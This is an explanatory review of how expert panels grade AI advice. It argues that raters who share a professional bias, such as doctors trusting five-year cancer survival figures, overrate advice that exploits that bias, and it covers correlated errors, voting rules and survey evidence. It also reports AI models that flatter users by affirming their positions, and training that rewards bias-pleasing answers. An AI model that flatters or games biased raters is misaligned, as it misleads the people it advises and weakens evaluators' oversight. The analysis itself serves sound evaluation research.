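# Why experts who share a bias can miss AI advice that exploits it

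## How expert panels judge AI advice, and what a shared bias does

An expert panel is a group of professionals whose combined ratings are used to measure the quality of advice. People who build and test artificial intelligence (AI) systems use these panels when nobody can yet know whether the advice was right. Suppose a health official asks an AI system whether to offer a cancer screening test. The system recommends the test and cites better five-year survival among the patients whose cancer it found. All three doctors on a panel rate the answer excellent. Better five-year survival does not establish that a screening test saves lives, but surveys have found that many practising doctors believe it does. If these three believe it too, they gave the highest rating to an argument they would have made themselves.

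A shared bias is an error of judgement that most members of a profession make in the same direction. Advice exploits the bias when raters approve it because of that error rather than its merit, whether or not anyone intends this. The claim is that a panel from a single profession will tend to miss such exploitation. This sounds plausible but is hard to test, because people usually turn to a panel when they have nothing better to check the answers against.

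### From answers to a score

Medical researchers used expert panels long before panels were used to judge AI. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies, 30 of them on psychiatric disorders, in which a group of experts settled each patient's diagnosis. This is common when no single error-free test exists. Advice is also hard to judge because its effects take time to appear. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mental health the effects of a reply unfold over months and years, and the same reply may help one person and harm another. When experts grade a reply, there is no ground truth, meaning no fact against which to check their judgement.

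Their study is a good example of the procedure. The researchers wrote prompts describing symptoms of varying severity and gave 90 to each of four AI models, producing 360 answers. They wrote a rubric (a list of scoring criteria) for rating each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including correctness, empathy and likelihood of harm. Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rubric and discussing their differences. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had produced which, for a total of 8,640 ratings. Researchers usually then average such ratings.

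Other panels compare answers instead of scoring them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI on the work of 44 occupations. Graders from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by human professionals. The test covered 220 tasks. Each model produced three samples per task, and three graders judged each sample. A model's score was the share of comparisons it won or tied. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a third arrangement, in which two experts label each item independently and a senior expert rules where they differ. A larger group decides cases of deep disagreement, by majority vote if necessary.

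Finally, researchers measure how closely the raters agree, which is called inter-rater reliability. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than they would by chance. Goldfarb and colleagues aim for an alpha of at least 0.67. Jafari and colleagues mainly use the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the answers. For their psychiatrists, it ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 depending on the factor, well below the customary minimum of 0.40.

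Neither formula accounts for whether the ratings are correct, so raters who agree on every answer get an alpha of 1 even if they all make the same mistakes. Discussion can also raise agreement without showing whether the panel is right. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts on neurodegenerative disease reached 52% consensus on eleven written cases when they worked alone and 94% after a meeting. Their average confidence was 85% before the meeting and did not rise. Because there was no gold standard, the 94% measures only agreement.

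Readers of panel studies often cannot tell who sat on the panel. Bertens and colleagues reviewed 81 such studies and found that 67 gave incomplete information on key parts of their method, and a quarter left out details of the panel's make-up. Of the 61 panels whose members' fields were reported, 37 included more than one field. OpenAI, by contrast, deliberately used single-discipline panels, giving each occupation's work to graders from that occupation.

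### Where a shared bias comes from

Sometimes a whole profession lacks a fact. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested the hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands in between, he infected the patients and made his hunches come true. Applying what he knew more carefully would not have saved them. He needed to learn that his unwashed hands were spreading the disease, and any panel of colleagues who shared his ignorance would have needed to learn it too.

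A rule of thumb is a different case because the professional has the relevant knowledge but does not use it. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky asked experienced methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose in realistic situations. They answered from intuition and chose badly, breaking rules they certainly knew. More teaching would not have helped them. Tversky and Kahneman recommended that researchers calculate the sample size instead of relying on intuition. Time pressure makes such shortcuts more tempting, and panel work can be heavy. Each of the three psychiatrists had to give 2,880 ratings.

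The third source is commitment to a theory or to the current consensus. An expert who holds a theory firmly will use extra time to apply it more thoroughly and will interpret new facts through it, so teaching and calculation do little to correct the bias. If anything helps, it is a rater who does not hold the theory. The interviews with the psychiatrists show such commitments. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, Expert B whether it would keep the person engaged enough to seek help, and Expert C whether it fitted the user's culture and made clear that the user was talking to an AI. On the factor for boundaries and disclaimers, Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 answers, while Expert A's ratings ranged from 3 to 5. The shared rubric and the practice session had not changed either expert's approach.

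Jafari and colleagues take this as evidence that averaging expert ratings can yield a number that matches no expert's actual view. It also counts against the assumption that a profession always has one bias to exploit, since these psychiatrists had at least three outlooks. But the disagreement was visible only because the researchers had chosen psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations. Three psychiatrists who shared Expert A's outlook would probably have agreed far more, and the reliability statistic would have been much higher.

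### When experience corrects the error

Years of practice don't always remove such errors. Kahneman spent much of his career documenting flawed intuitions, and Klein spent much of his studying firefighters and others whose intuitions work. They wrote their article expecting to disagree and found that they mostly agreed. In their account, expert intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that are consistently related to what happens next, and the expert needs prolonged practice in it with quick, clear feedback. A nurse in a neonatal ward who senses an infection before the blood test comes back meets both conditions. Someone who picks individual stocks doesn't meet the first, however long their career. The typhoid physician had plenty of feedback, but it was misleading, and they borrow the term "wicked" for environments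 like his.

These conditions are hard for panels to meet. People convene a panel because outcomes are unknown or slow to arrive, so its members have had little chance to learn from them. The members can't rely on their own sense of certainty either, since Kahneman and Klein hold that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is valid. They add that expertise is usually "fractionated", meaning that the same person is skilled at some tasks of a job and unskilled at others, and has no clear sense of which are which. A doctor may be excellent at spotting a sick patient, where the answer comes within days, but poor at judging whether a screening programme lowers mortality.

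Goldfarb and colleagues cite the same article in favour of expert graders. They suggest that important tasks in healthcare diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet the conditions. But the article also reports an earlier review by James Shanteau, which listed intelligence analysts, court judges and psychiatrists among the occupations where experienced professionals performed poorly. Physicians appeared on both the good and bad lists. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that expert consensus is not objective truth and that an equally qualified panel might have set different standards.

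Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but a grader with a rubric and reference files can reason deliberately. OpenAI's graders took over an hour on average for each comparison. Taking that time should help a good deal against errors caused by rules of thumb, but rather less against errors caused by a missing fact or a theory the grader holds.

### Agreement and deference

Experts on a panel may approve wrong AI advice because they already believed it, or because they gave up a better judgement when the AI disagreed. The first is shared bias, and the second is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The final rating is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers need to record what each expert thought before seeing the advice.

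In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. About two weeks later, the experts estimated again, this time with an AI's estimate to consult. They followed the AI more closely when its estimate was near their own earlier, mistaken one. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more overall but appeared to weaken this effect. Rosbach and colleagues also describe an earlier study of doctors who judged the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the doctors revised it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all the errors.

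Experts also defer to bad AI advice, but in the pathology data this looks like the smaller problem. *Stuck on Suggestions (2026)* reports 560 AI-assisted estimates of tumour cell percentage. In 38 of them, about 7%, bad advice moved an expert's estimate from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. In another 29, good advice corrected a wrong estimate. The 7% understates how often bad advice misleads experts, because the 560 estimates include cases where the advice was good. Still, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance (2026)* summarises earlier research as finding that experts tend to rely on AI too little, discounting even superior recommendations, while novices rely on it too much.

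Studies of other professions also suggest that experts favour AI advice that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. *Just like I thought* tested automation bias against confirmation bias (the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports what one already believes) among officials who deal directly with the public. They too trusted the AI when it confirmed their professional judgement. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* describes the reverse, rejection bias, in which clinicians dismiss AI advice without due consideration when it contradicts their intuition. A panel with a shared bias could therefore overrate wrong advice that fits the bias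 and underrate correct advice that contradicts it.

Hiding the source of an answer, as OpenAI tried to do, weakens graders' deference to machines, although they could sometimes guess the source from the style. But it doesn't stop them from favoring arguments they already agree with, so a doctor who trusts five-year survival will like an argument that relies on it just as much without knowing who wrote it.

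### How advice comes to fit the bias

An AI system can come to give advice that fits a profession's errors without anyone planning it, most directly through the text it learns from. Much of what a language model learns about medicine comes from doctors, so if the textbooks and guidelines contain an error, the model may absorb it. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, the researchers Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier tested this possibility with short clinical scenarios for each of ten known biases.

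A shared bias can also affect a model through the ratings used to train it. Many developers train a model on human preferences: people compare its answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the first model to score well on those predictions. If the people are professionals with a shared bias, the training rewards answers that fit it. A small number of examples may be enough, as Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples adapted a model to a specialist task. Goldfarb and colleagues build automated judges that reproduce their experts' verdicts. Such a judge can match the experts closely and repeat their shared errors in every later evaluation, without an expert there to reconsider the verdicts.

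Finally, a model may adjust its answers to the person asking. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, reports a study in *Science* that found 11 AI models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than human respondents did. Participants trusted the flattering replies more and often described the models as objective or fair. This adjustment matters most when professionals consult a model in their own words. A panel that grades stored answers is less exposed to it, unless the prompts reveal what the questioner believes.

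### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong claim is that experts who share a bias cannot detect advice that exploits it, because they would check the advice with the same biased judgement. The weak claim is that they detect such advice less often than comparable raters without the bias.

The strong form of the claim is nearly true by definition when nobody on the panel knows the relevant fact, at least until somebody supplies it. It seems wrong when the shared bias is a rule of thumb, since the statisticians who chose poor sample sizes could have found the mistake if something had prompted them to calculate. Commitment to a theory falls somewhere between these cases, because an expert may know exactly what a critic would object to and still think the advice correct. Experts are unlikely to discover by self-examination whether a bias has swayed them. Requarth describes an experiment in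 which researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The listings swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it.

Testing the weak form means giving the same answers, with their faults known in advance, to raters who have the bias and raters who do not. The test also needs a baseline, because experts miss plenty of errors that don't appeal to any bias. *EduPanel (2026)*, a paper on an AI judge of teaching videos, planted errors in the judge's output. Experts caught 44% of them and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct output. Catching an error did not always lead them to change a score. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A panel that misses half of the errors its profession is prone to may therefore be doing no worse than experts do on other errors.

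## Theory: why adding raters does not remove an error they share

A simple model separates the errors that a larger panel can fix from those it can't. Treat each rating as a sum of three parts:

$$r_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the rating that expert $j$ gives to answer $i$, and $q_i$ is the answer's true quality on the same scale. The shared bias $b_i$ is the amount by which the profession overrates or underrates that answer. The last term, $e_{ij}$, is individual noise from sources such as fatigue or personal taste, which raises some experts' ratings, lowers others', and averages to zero.

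Suppose doctors rate the screening answer on a nine-point scale. It deserves a 4, but its survival argument appeals to them and adds 3 points. The noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 1.5. The average of $n$ ratings then settles around 7, with a standard error (the typical distance between the panel's average and that 7) of $1.5/\sqrt{n}$. With nine raters, the standard error is 0.5 and the usual 95% interval runs from about 6 to 8. With a hundred, the standard error is 0.15 and the interval runs from about 6.7 to 7.3. Neither interval includes 4, because adding raters narrows the interval around 7 without moving it toward the correct score.

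The expected squared error of the average is $b^2 + \sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This is 11.25 for one rater, 9.25 for nine and 9.02 for a hundred. Nine raters remove most of the error that averaging can remove, but the 9 points due to the bias remain.

Adding raters leaves the experts' average bias in place, even when their individual biases differ. If one doctor overrates the answer by 5 points and another by 1, their differences from the profession's average bias cancel out in a large panel. The panel's score then approaches the true quality plus the average bias. So a large panel helps when members of a profession err in opposite directions, because their average bias is close to zero.

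### How a shared bias raises agreement

A bias that adds 3 points to every answer leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. It does harm only when somebody compares the scores with a pass mark or with another panel's scores. But the survival argument appears in some answers and not in others, so the bias varies from answer to answer, and this raises inter-rater reliability. In the model, the intraclass correlation is

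$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(b)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

as long as bias and quality are unrelated. If quality and noise each have a variance of 1 and there is no shared bias, this gives 0.50. A shared bias with a variance of 2 lifts it to 0.75. Meanwhile, the correlation between a single rating and true quality falls from 0.71 to 0.50. For the average of nine raters it falls from 0.95 to 0.57, and no number of raters can lift it above 0.58. A researcher who looked only at reliability would prefer the biased panel.

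The psychiatrists' ratings in the study by Jafari and colleagues had intraclass correlations below 0.30. On this model, merit and shared bias together accounted for less than 30% of the variation in those ratings. A low correlation therefore limits how much a shared bias can contribute. A high correlation could come from merit, bias or both.

AI reviewers are a real example of raters that agree without much validity. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The AI reviewers' scores correlated 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Human scores are not ground truth, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the AI reviewers were wrong. Human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did, but the people who decided on acceptance had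 read the human reviews.

Correlated errors are errors that two judges make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much they shrink a panel. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\gamma$, then $n$ members are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\gamma$. At a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand members are worth about ten. In the example with a bias variance of 2 and a noise variance of 1, the correlation between two raters' errors is two-thirds. Nine experts are then worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no panel is worth more than 1.5.

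### Majorities and single objections

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is a famous argument for letting panels vote. If voters choosing between two options judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than any one of them. As *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

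When most members are wrong, the same arithmetic makes a panel's majority vote less reliable than a single member. Suppose that 24% of a profession can see the flaw in an answer, which is roughly what one survey of doctors suggests for the survival argument. If nine members are drawn at random, the number who see the flaw follows a binomial distribution. The chance that at least five of them see it is about 4%, compared with 24% for one doctor picked at random. With 25 members, the chance that a majority sees it falls to about 0.2%.

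But the chance that at least one of the nine sees the flaw is $1 - 0.76^9$, or about 92%. It is 56% for a panel of three and 99.9% for a panel of 25. A larger panel is therefore more likely to include someone who sees the flaw, and also more likely to outvote them. A majority rule or an average discards this dissent, which is the most useful information the panel produced.

Acting on a single objection has a cost, because experts also object to sound answers. If each of nine members wrongly objects to a sound answer 10% of the time (the false-alarm rate in *EduPanel*), independently of the others, the results depend heavily on how many objections the rule requires:

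| Objections needed, out of nine | Flawed answers caught | Sound answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 61% |
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 37% | 5% |
| 5 (a majority) | 4% | 0.1% |

Suppose that 10 of 100 answers contain the flaw. Under the one-objection rule, the panel flags about nine of those 10, along with 55 of the 90 sound answers. It therefore makes more sense to look up the evidence after a single objection than to reject the answer, because checking a sound answer is less wasteful than discarding it.

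The 92% also depends on drawing members at random from the whole profession. Suppose instead that organisers recruit each panel from a single training programme. In half the programmes nobody sees the flaw, and in the other half 48% do. The profession's overall share is still 24%, but the chance that a panel of nine includes anyone who sees the flaw drops to about 50%.

### Programs that failed together

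Software engineers tested the independence assumption on computer programs, which are much easier to check than advice. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions give. Engineers hoped that the versions would fail independently, so that the majority would rarely be wrong.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had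 been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases. The reported test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases, a tenth as many. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. Neither attending different universities nor having more experience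 prevented shared mistakes. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several faults in common with others.

Voting still helped. When Knight and Leveson combined the programs in threes, the trios were on average ten times more reliable than single programs (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity*, 2001), although some trios were less reliable than some single programs. The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

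### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on input $x$. If two programmers work separately, the chance that both fail on that input is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

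$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be the square of the average failure rate. The actual rate is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice joint failures will be more common than independence predicts. For example, suppose two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not 25%, because a tail on one coin makes the second condition more likely.

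For a panel, $\theta(x)$ is the share of the profession that misjudges answer $x$. Suppose 5% of experts misjudge each of 90 ordinary answers, while 76% misjudge each of ten answers that exploit a shared bias. An individual expert is wrong about 12% of the time. A majority of nine is wrong about 9.6% of the time, compared with about 0.2% if the errors were independent across the whole set. The majority corrects almost every mistake on the ordinary answers but misjudges nearly all the exploiting ones. Adding more experts pushes the error rate up towards 10%, because a larger panel is less likely to have a majority that happens to judge an exploiting answer correctly. A good average record therefore doesn't show that a panel can catch answers that exploit a shared bias.

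Using different methods can reduce shared errors more than separate work alone. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written with deliberately different methods. In their version, a covariance between what is hard for one method and what is hard for the other replaces the variance, and this covariance can be negative. If one of the coins has a 40% chance of landing tails exactly when the other has a 60% chance, both land tails only 24% of the time.

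This is the theoretical case for a cross-disciplinary panel, one that includes members of other professions or specialties with relevant knowledge. A statistician may easily fault the survival argument but struggle to judge a clinical detail, while a doctor may have the opposite problem. But Littlewood and colleagues show that a second method that fails on different inputs can still make the pair worse if it is much less reliable than the first. They also show that diversity can make a two-out-of-three majority worse. Diversity helps most clearly when one sound judgement is enough, which again favours giving weight to a single objection.

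### How real panels depart from the theory

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions of Condorcet's original theorem: voters are equally competent, more likely to be right than wrong, and independent of each other and of outside influence, and each chooses one of two options. Panels that grade advice usually break several of these assumptions. They often use scales with five or more points, and their members differ in skill. The psychiatrists were also not fully independent, because they had practised together before rating alone.

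Unequal skill is the least serious problem. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* notes that the theorem still holds for large groups of independent voters if their average competence is above one half. Outside influence is worse, since one highly influential source can limit the accuracy of a group of any size. Suppose each panel member adopts a senior colleague's view 60% of the time and otherwise judges alone, with an 80% chance of being right. When the senior colleague is wrong, each member is right only 32% of the time, and the majority of a large panel will almost certainly be wrong too. A textbook or guideline that all the members have read can have the same effect, even if they never talk to each other.

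The assumption that voters are usually right needs its own evidence. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that applying the theorem may not be adequate without particular evidence of competence. That evidence is hard to get when the outcomes of the advice are unknown.

Adding an AI model as an extra rater won't necessarily restore independence, because the model may have learned the same errors from medical text. It may also copy the people it is supposed to check. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 cases that found a model repeated all of a clinician's listed diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician and 3% when it answered first. The paper proposes that before adopting a model, hospitals measure how often it and clinicians are wrong on the same cases.

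### Choosing answers by panel score

People also use panel scores to choose between answers or to train a model to give answers that score well. A biased panel can still be useful for this because its scores contain some information about quality. High-scoring answers will therefore usually be better than average, though by less than it seems.

If quality and bias are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve and they are related linearly), the expected quality of an answer rises with its panel score as long as

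$$\mathrm{Cov}(q, b) > -\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

In the earlier example, quality has a variance of 1, shared bias has a variance of 2, and nine raters each add noise with a variance of 1. If quality and bias are unrelated, an answer that scores two standard deviations above average has an expected quality 1.1 points above average and an expected bias 2.3 points above average. Selecting high-scoring answers therefore improves the advice, but it increases the bias about twice as much.

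If the covariance is instead −1.2, better answers tend to appeal less to the profession's bias. An answer with a panel score two standard deviations above average then has an expected quality about 0.5 points below average and an expected bias 1.9 points above average, so choosing by score makes the advice worse. This could happen if the good answers explain why survival rates mislead and the bad answers rely on them.

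This reversal occurs only if quality and bias are strongly opposed and bias varies more across the answers than quality does. When the answers range from excellent to hopeless, quality usually determines which one wins. The risk is greater when all the answers come from capable models and differ little in quality, because even a modest bias can then determine the winner.

How strictly people select also matters when the distributions are not normal. Suppose 1% of the answers in a pool exploit a bias and the rest do not. The exploiting answers are on average 2 points worse than the rest, but the bias adds 6 points to their scores. Quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and the panel is large enough for noise not to matter. Keeping the top half of the pool raises average quality by about 0.75 points. Keeping only the top 1% lowers it by about 1 point, because about 85% of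 the chosen answers are exploiting ones. A panel that filters out poor answers well could therefore be bad at finding the best one.

### Why ratings alone cannot reveal the bias

All of these examples assume that we know how much of a score is quality and how much is bias, but we can't learn this from a panel's ratings. If we add 3 to an answer's quality in the model and subtract 3 from its bias, every predicted rating stays the same. More raters give a better estimate of the sum $q_i + b_i$, but they don't help us separate quality from bias.

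*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about inferring what people want from what they do. It describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents their wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's irrationality. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

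They show that preferring the simplest explanation fails too. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. A third reverses both parts of the sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite of what we thought and is systematically bad at getting it. This third explanation is about as simple as the sensible one because it only requires changing two signs.

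The three doctors may want to save lives but misunderstand survival statistics, or they may understand the statistics and value early diagnosis for its own sake. Their high ratings fit both explanations equally well. To choose between them, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. We can't get these assumptions from observing the behaviour alone. People make them about each other all the time and often agree, but colleagues in one profession may also share the same mistaken assumption about what makes a good argument.

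Adding raters from a second profession helps only partly. If economists rate the same answer 3 points lower than doctors do, the two groups' average biases differ by about 3 points, but the gap doesn't show which group is wrong, or whether both are. Under a proposed voting rule called "surprisingly popular", raters also predict how others will vote, which provides information that ordinary ratings lack.

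The problem is easier to solve for factual advice than for preferences, because evidence from outside the panel can show whether the advice is correct. If a good trial finds that a screening test does not reduce deaths, an answer that says it does is wrong on that point, however many doctors approve of it. Researchers can then measure how far the panel overrated the answer.

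## Survey experiments: doctors who preferred misleading evidence

Cancer screening is a good subject for measuring a shared bias because researchers can check doctors' beliefs against trials that counted deaths. Several research groups have asked doctors how they interpret five-year survival, the statistic that the three doctors in the screening example found convincing.

### How survival can rise while deaths stay the same

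Five-year survival is the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?* (Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) describes two ways screening can raise this share without preventing any deaths.

Lead-time bias is one reason survival rates can mislead. Imagine a group of patients who learn at 67, because of symptoms, that they have cancer, and who all die at 70. Their five-year survival is 0%. If screening finds the same cancers at 60 and the patients still die at 70, their five-year survival is 100%, because they were diagnosed seven years earlier, even though nobody lived any longer.

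The other is overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have progressed. Suppose that 1,000 people have a progressive cancer and 400 of them are alive five years later, a survival rate of 40%. Screening the same population also turns up 2,000 people with cancers that don't progress, all of whom are alive five years later. Survival is now 2,400 out of 3,000, or 80%, but the same 600 people have died.

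Neither bias affects cancer mortality, which is the number of cancer deaths divided by the number of people in the study, diagnosed or not. A committee of the US National Cancer Institute therefore concluded that lower mortality in a randomised trial is the only statistic that reliably proves a screening test saves lives. The confusion is understandable, because survival is a reliable measure in trials of treatments. Survival in those trials is counted from when patients join, so if 10% die within a year, 90% have survived. In screening studies it is counted from diagnosis, and screening changes the date of diagnosis.

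Gigerenzer and Wegwarth (2013), in *Five year survival rates can mislead*, give the real example of Rudy Giuliani, who claimed while running for US president in 2007 that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States and would have been only 44% in England. Mortality from the disease was about the same in both countries, but American doctors screened more men. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth also cite an analysis of the 20 most common solid tumours over 50 years, in which changes in survival did not correlate with changes in mortality. Better survival therefore doesn't show whether a screening test is useful.

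### One cancer described in two ways

Wegwarth and colleagues surveyed 412 US primary care doctors online, 297 in 2010 and 115 in 2011. Every doctor read about two hypothetical screening tests, both of which were free and non-invasive and found treatable cancers. The researchers randomised only the order of the tests, which made no difference, so the main comparison is between each doctor's answers about the two tests.

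For one test, the doctors learned that five-year survival was 68% without screening and 99% with it. For the other, they learned that screening reduced cancer deaths from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. All these figures were for prostate cancer, but the researchers concealed this so that the doctors would not answer from what they already believed about prostate screening. The survival rates came from US records for 1975 and 2006, before and after screening became common, and the death rates from a European trial.

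When shown the survival figures, 69% of the doctors said they would definitely recommend the test, compared with 23% when shown the mortality figures. The gap narrows to 95% versus 70% if we include those who would probably recommend it. About four in five said that the test with the survival figures saved lives, although survival figures alone can't show this. Only 17% correctly said they couldn't tell.

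Nearly half of the doctors who believed that this test saved lives wrote that it would prevent 300 to 310 cancer deaths per 1,000 people screened, apparently because they had subtracted 68% from 99%. The European trial had found a reduction of about 0.4 deaths per 1,000 over five years, so their estimates were about 750 times too high. When the doctors saw the mortality figures instead, more than half gave a reasonable estimate.

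Further irrelevant evidence made the doctors more enthusiastic about screening. The researchers added that screening raised the share of cancers found at the earliest stage from 36% to 54%. This made 68% of the doctors more likely to recommend it, although a test can raise that share even if it causes deaths. For the test described with mortality figures, the researchers added that diagnoses rose from 27 to 46 per 1,000. That is about 47 extra diagnoses for every death prevented, which should have alerted the doctors to possible overdiagnosis. Yet 62% became more likely to recommend the test, and half now expected it to save even more lives.

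The doctors also answered a direct question about what proves that a screening test saves lives. Most (81%) gave the correct answer, lower mortality in a randomised trial, but 76% said that better five-year survival among patients whose cancers were found by screening was proof, and 47% said that finding more cancers was.

### Large numbers or the wrong statistic?

The two descriptions differed in the apparent size of the benefit as well as in the kind of statistic. A rise of 31 percentage points looks much larger than a fall of 0.4 per 1,000, and even a doctor who understood both statistics might hesitate to "definitely recommend" a test with such a small benefit. The scenarios also left out harms such as false alarms and unnecessary surgery, so we don't know how the doctors would have weighed them against the benefits.

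Other research suggests that the apparent size of a benefit matters a great deal. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) reports a study in which absolute survival rates made a treatment's benefit look smallest and relative reductions in mortality made it look greatest. If Wegwarth and colleagues had presented the fall from 2 to 1.6 deaths per 1,000 as a 20% relative reduction, the gap between the two tests would probably have been smaller.

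But size can't explain the answers to the direct questions, which contained no figures. There, most doctors accepted both statistics as proof rather than preferring the misleading one. At least 57% must have accepted both, since 76% and 81% add up to 157%. A panel of such doctors would probably overrate an answer that relied on survival, but might not mark down one that relied on mortality. The doctors preferred the bad argument only when it came with the more impressive numbers, as it often will in practice.

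An earlier German study, *Deceiving Numbers* (Wegwarth, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, 2011), helps show how doctors respond to both kinds of evidence for the same test. It surveyed 65 specialists in internal medicine. With survival figures alone, 66% recommended screening, and with mortality figures alone, 8% did. With both, 31% did, so the mortality figures partly offset the survival figures. Adding another irrelevant statistic, the number of cancers found, raised the share to 55% and undid much of that effect.

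### The same questions in Peru and Britain

*Cancer screening risk literacy of physicians in training* (Petrova, Mas and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that avoids the problem of comparing different statistics. In Lima, 172 residents, interns and senior medical students each read about a patient who wanted advice on screening for an unnamed cancer. A randomly chosen half saw mortality fall from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 with screening, and the other half saw it stay at 2. In both versions, screening found many more cancers.

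The trainees therefore had the relevant statistic in front of them and only had to notice whether it changed. On a six-point scale, their average recommendation was 4.16 for the useful test and 3.91 for the useless one. Only half of them could say correctly whether the test saved lives. Those who understood the data poorly recommended both tests about equally, while those who understood it well tended to advise against the useless one. Part of this link comes from how the researchers measured understanding. One of their five questions asked whether the test saved lives, so a trainee who wrongly believed it did scored lower and also had a reason to recommend it.

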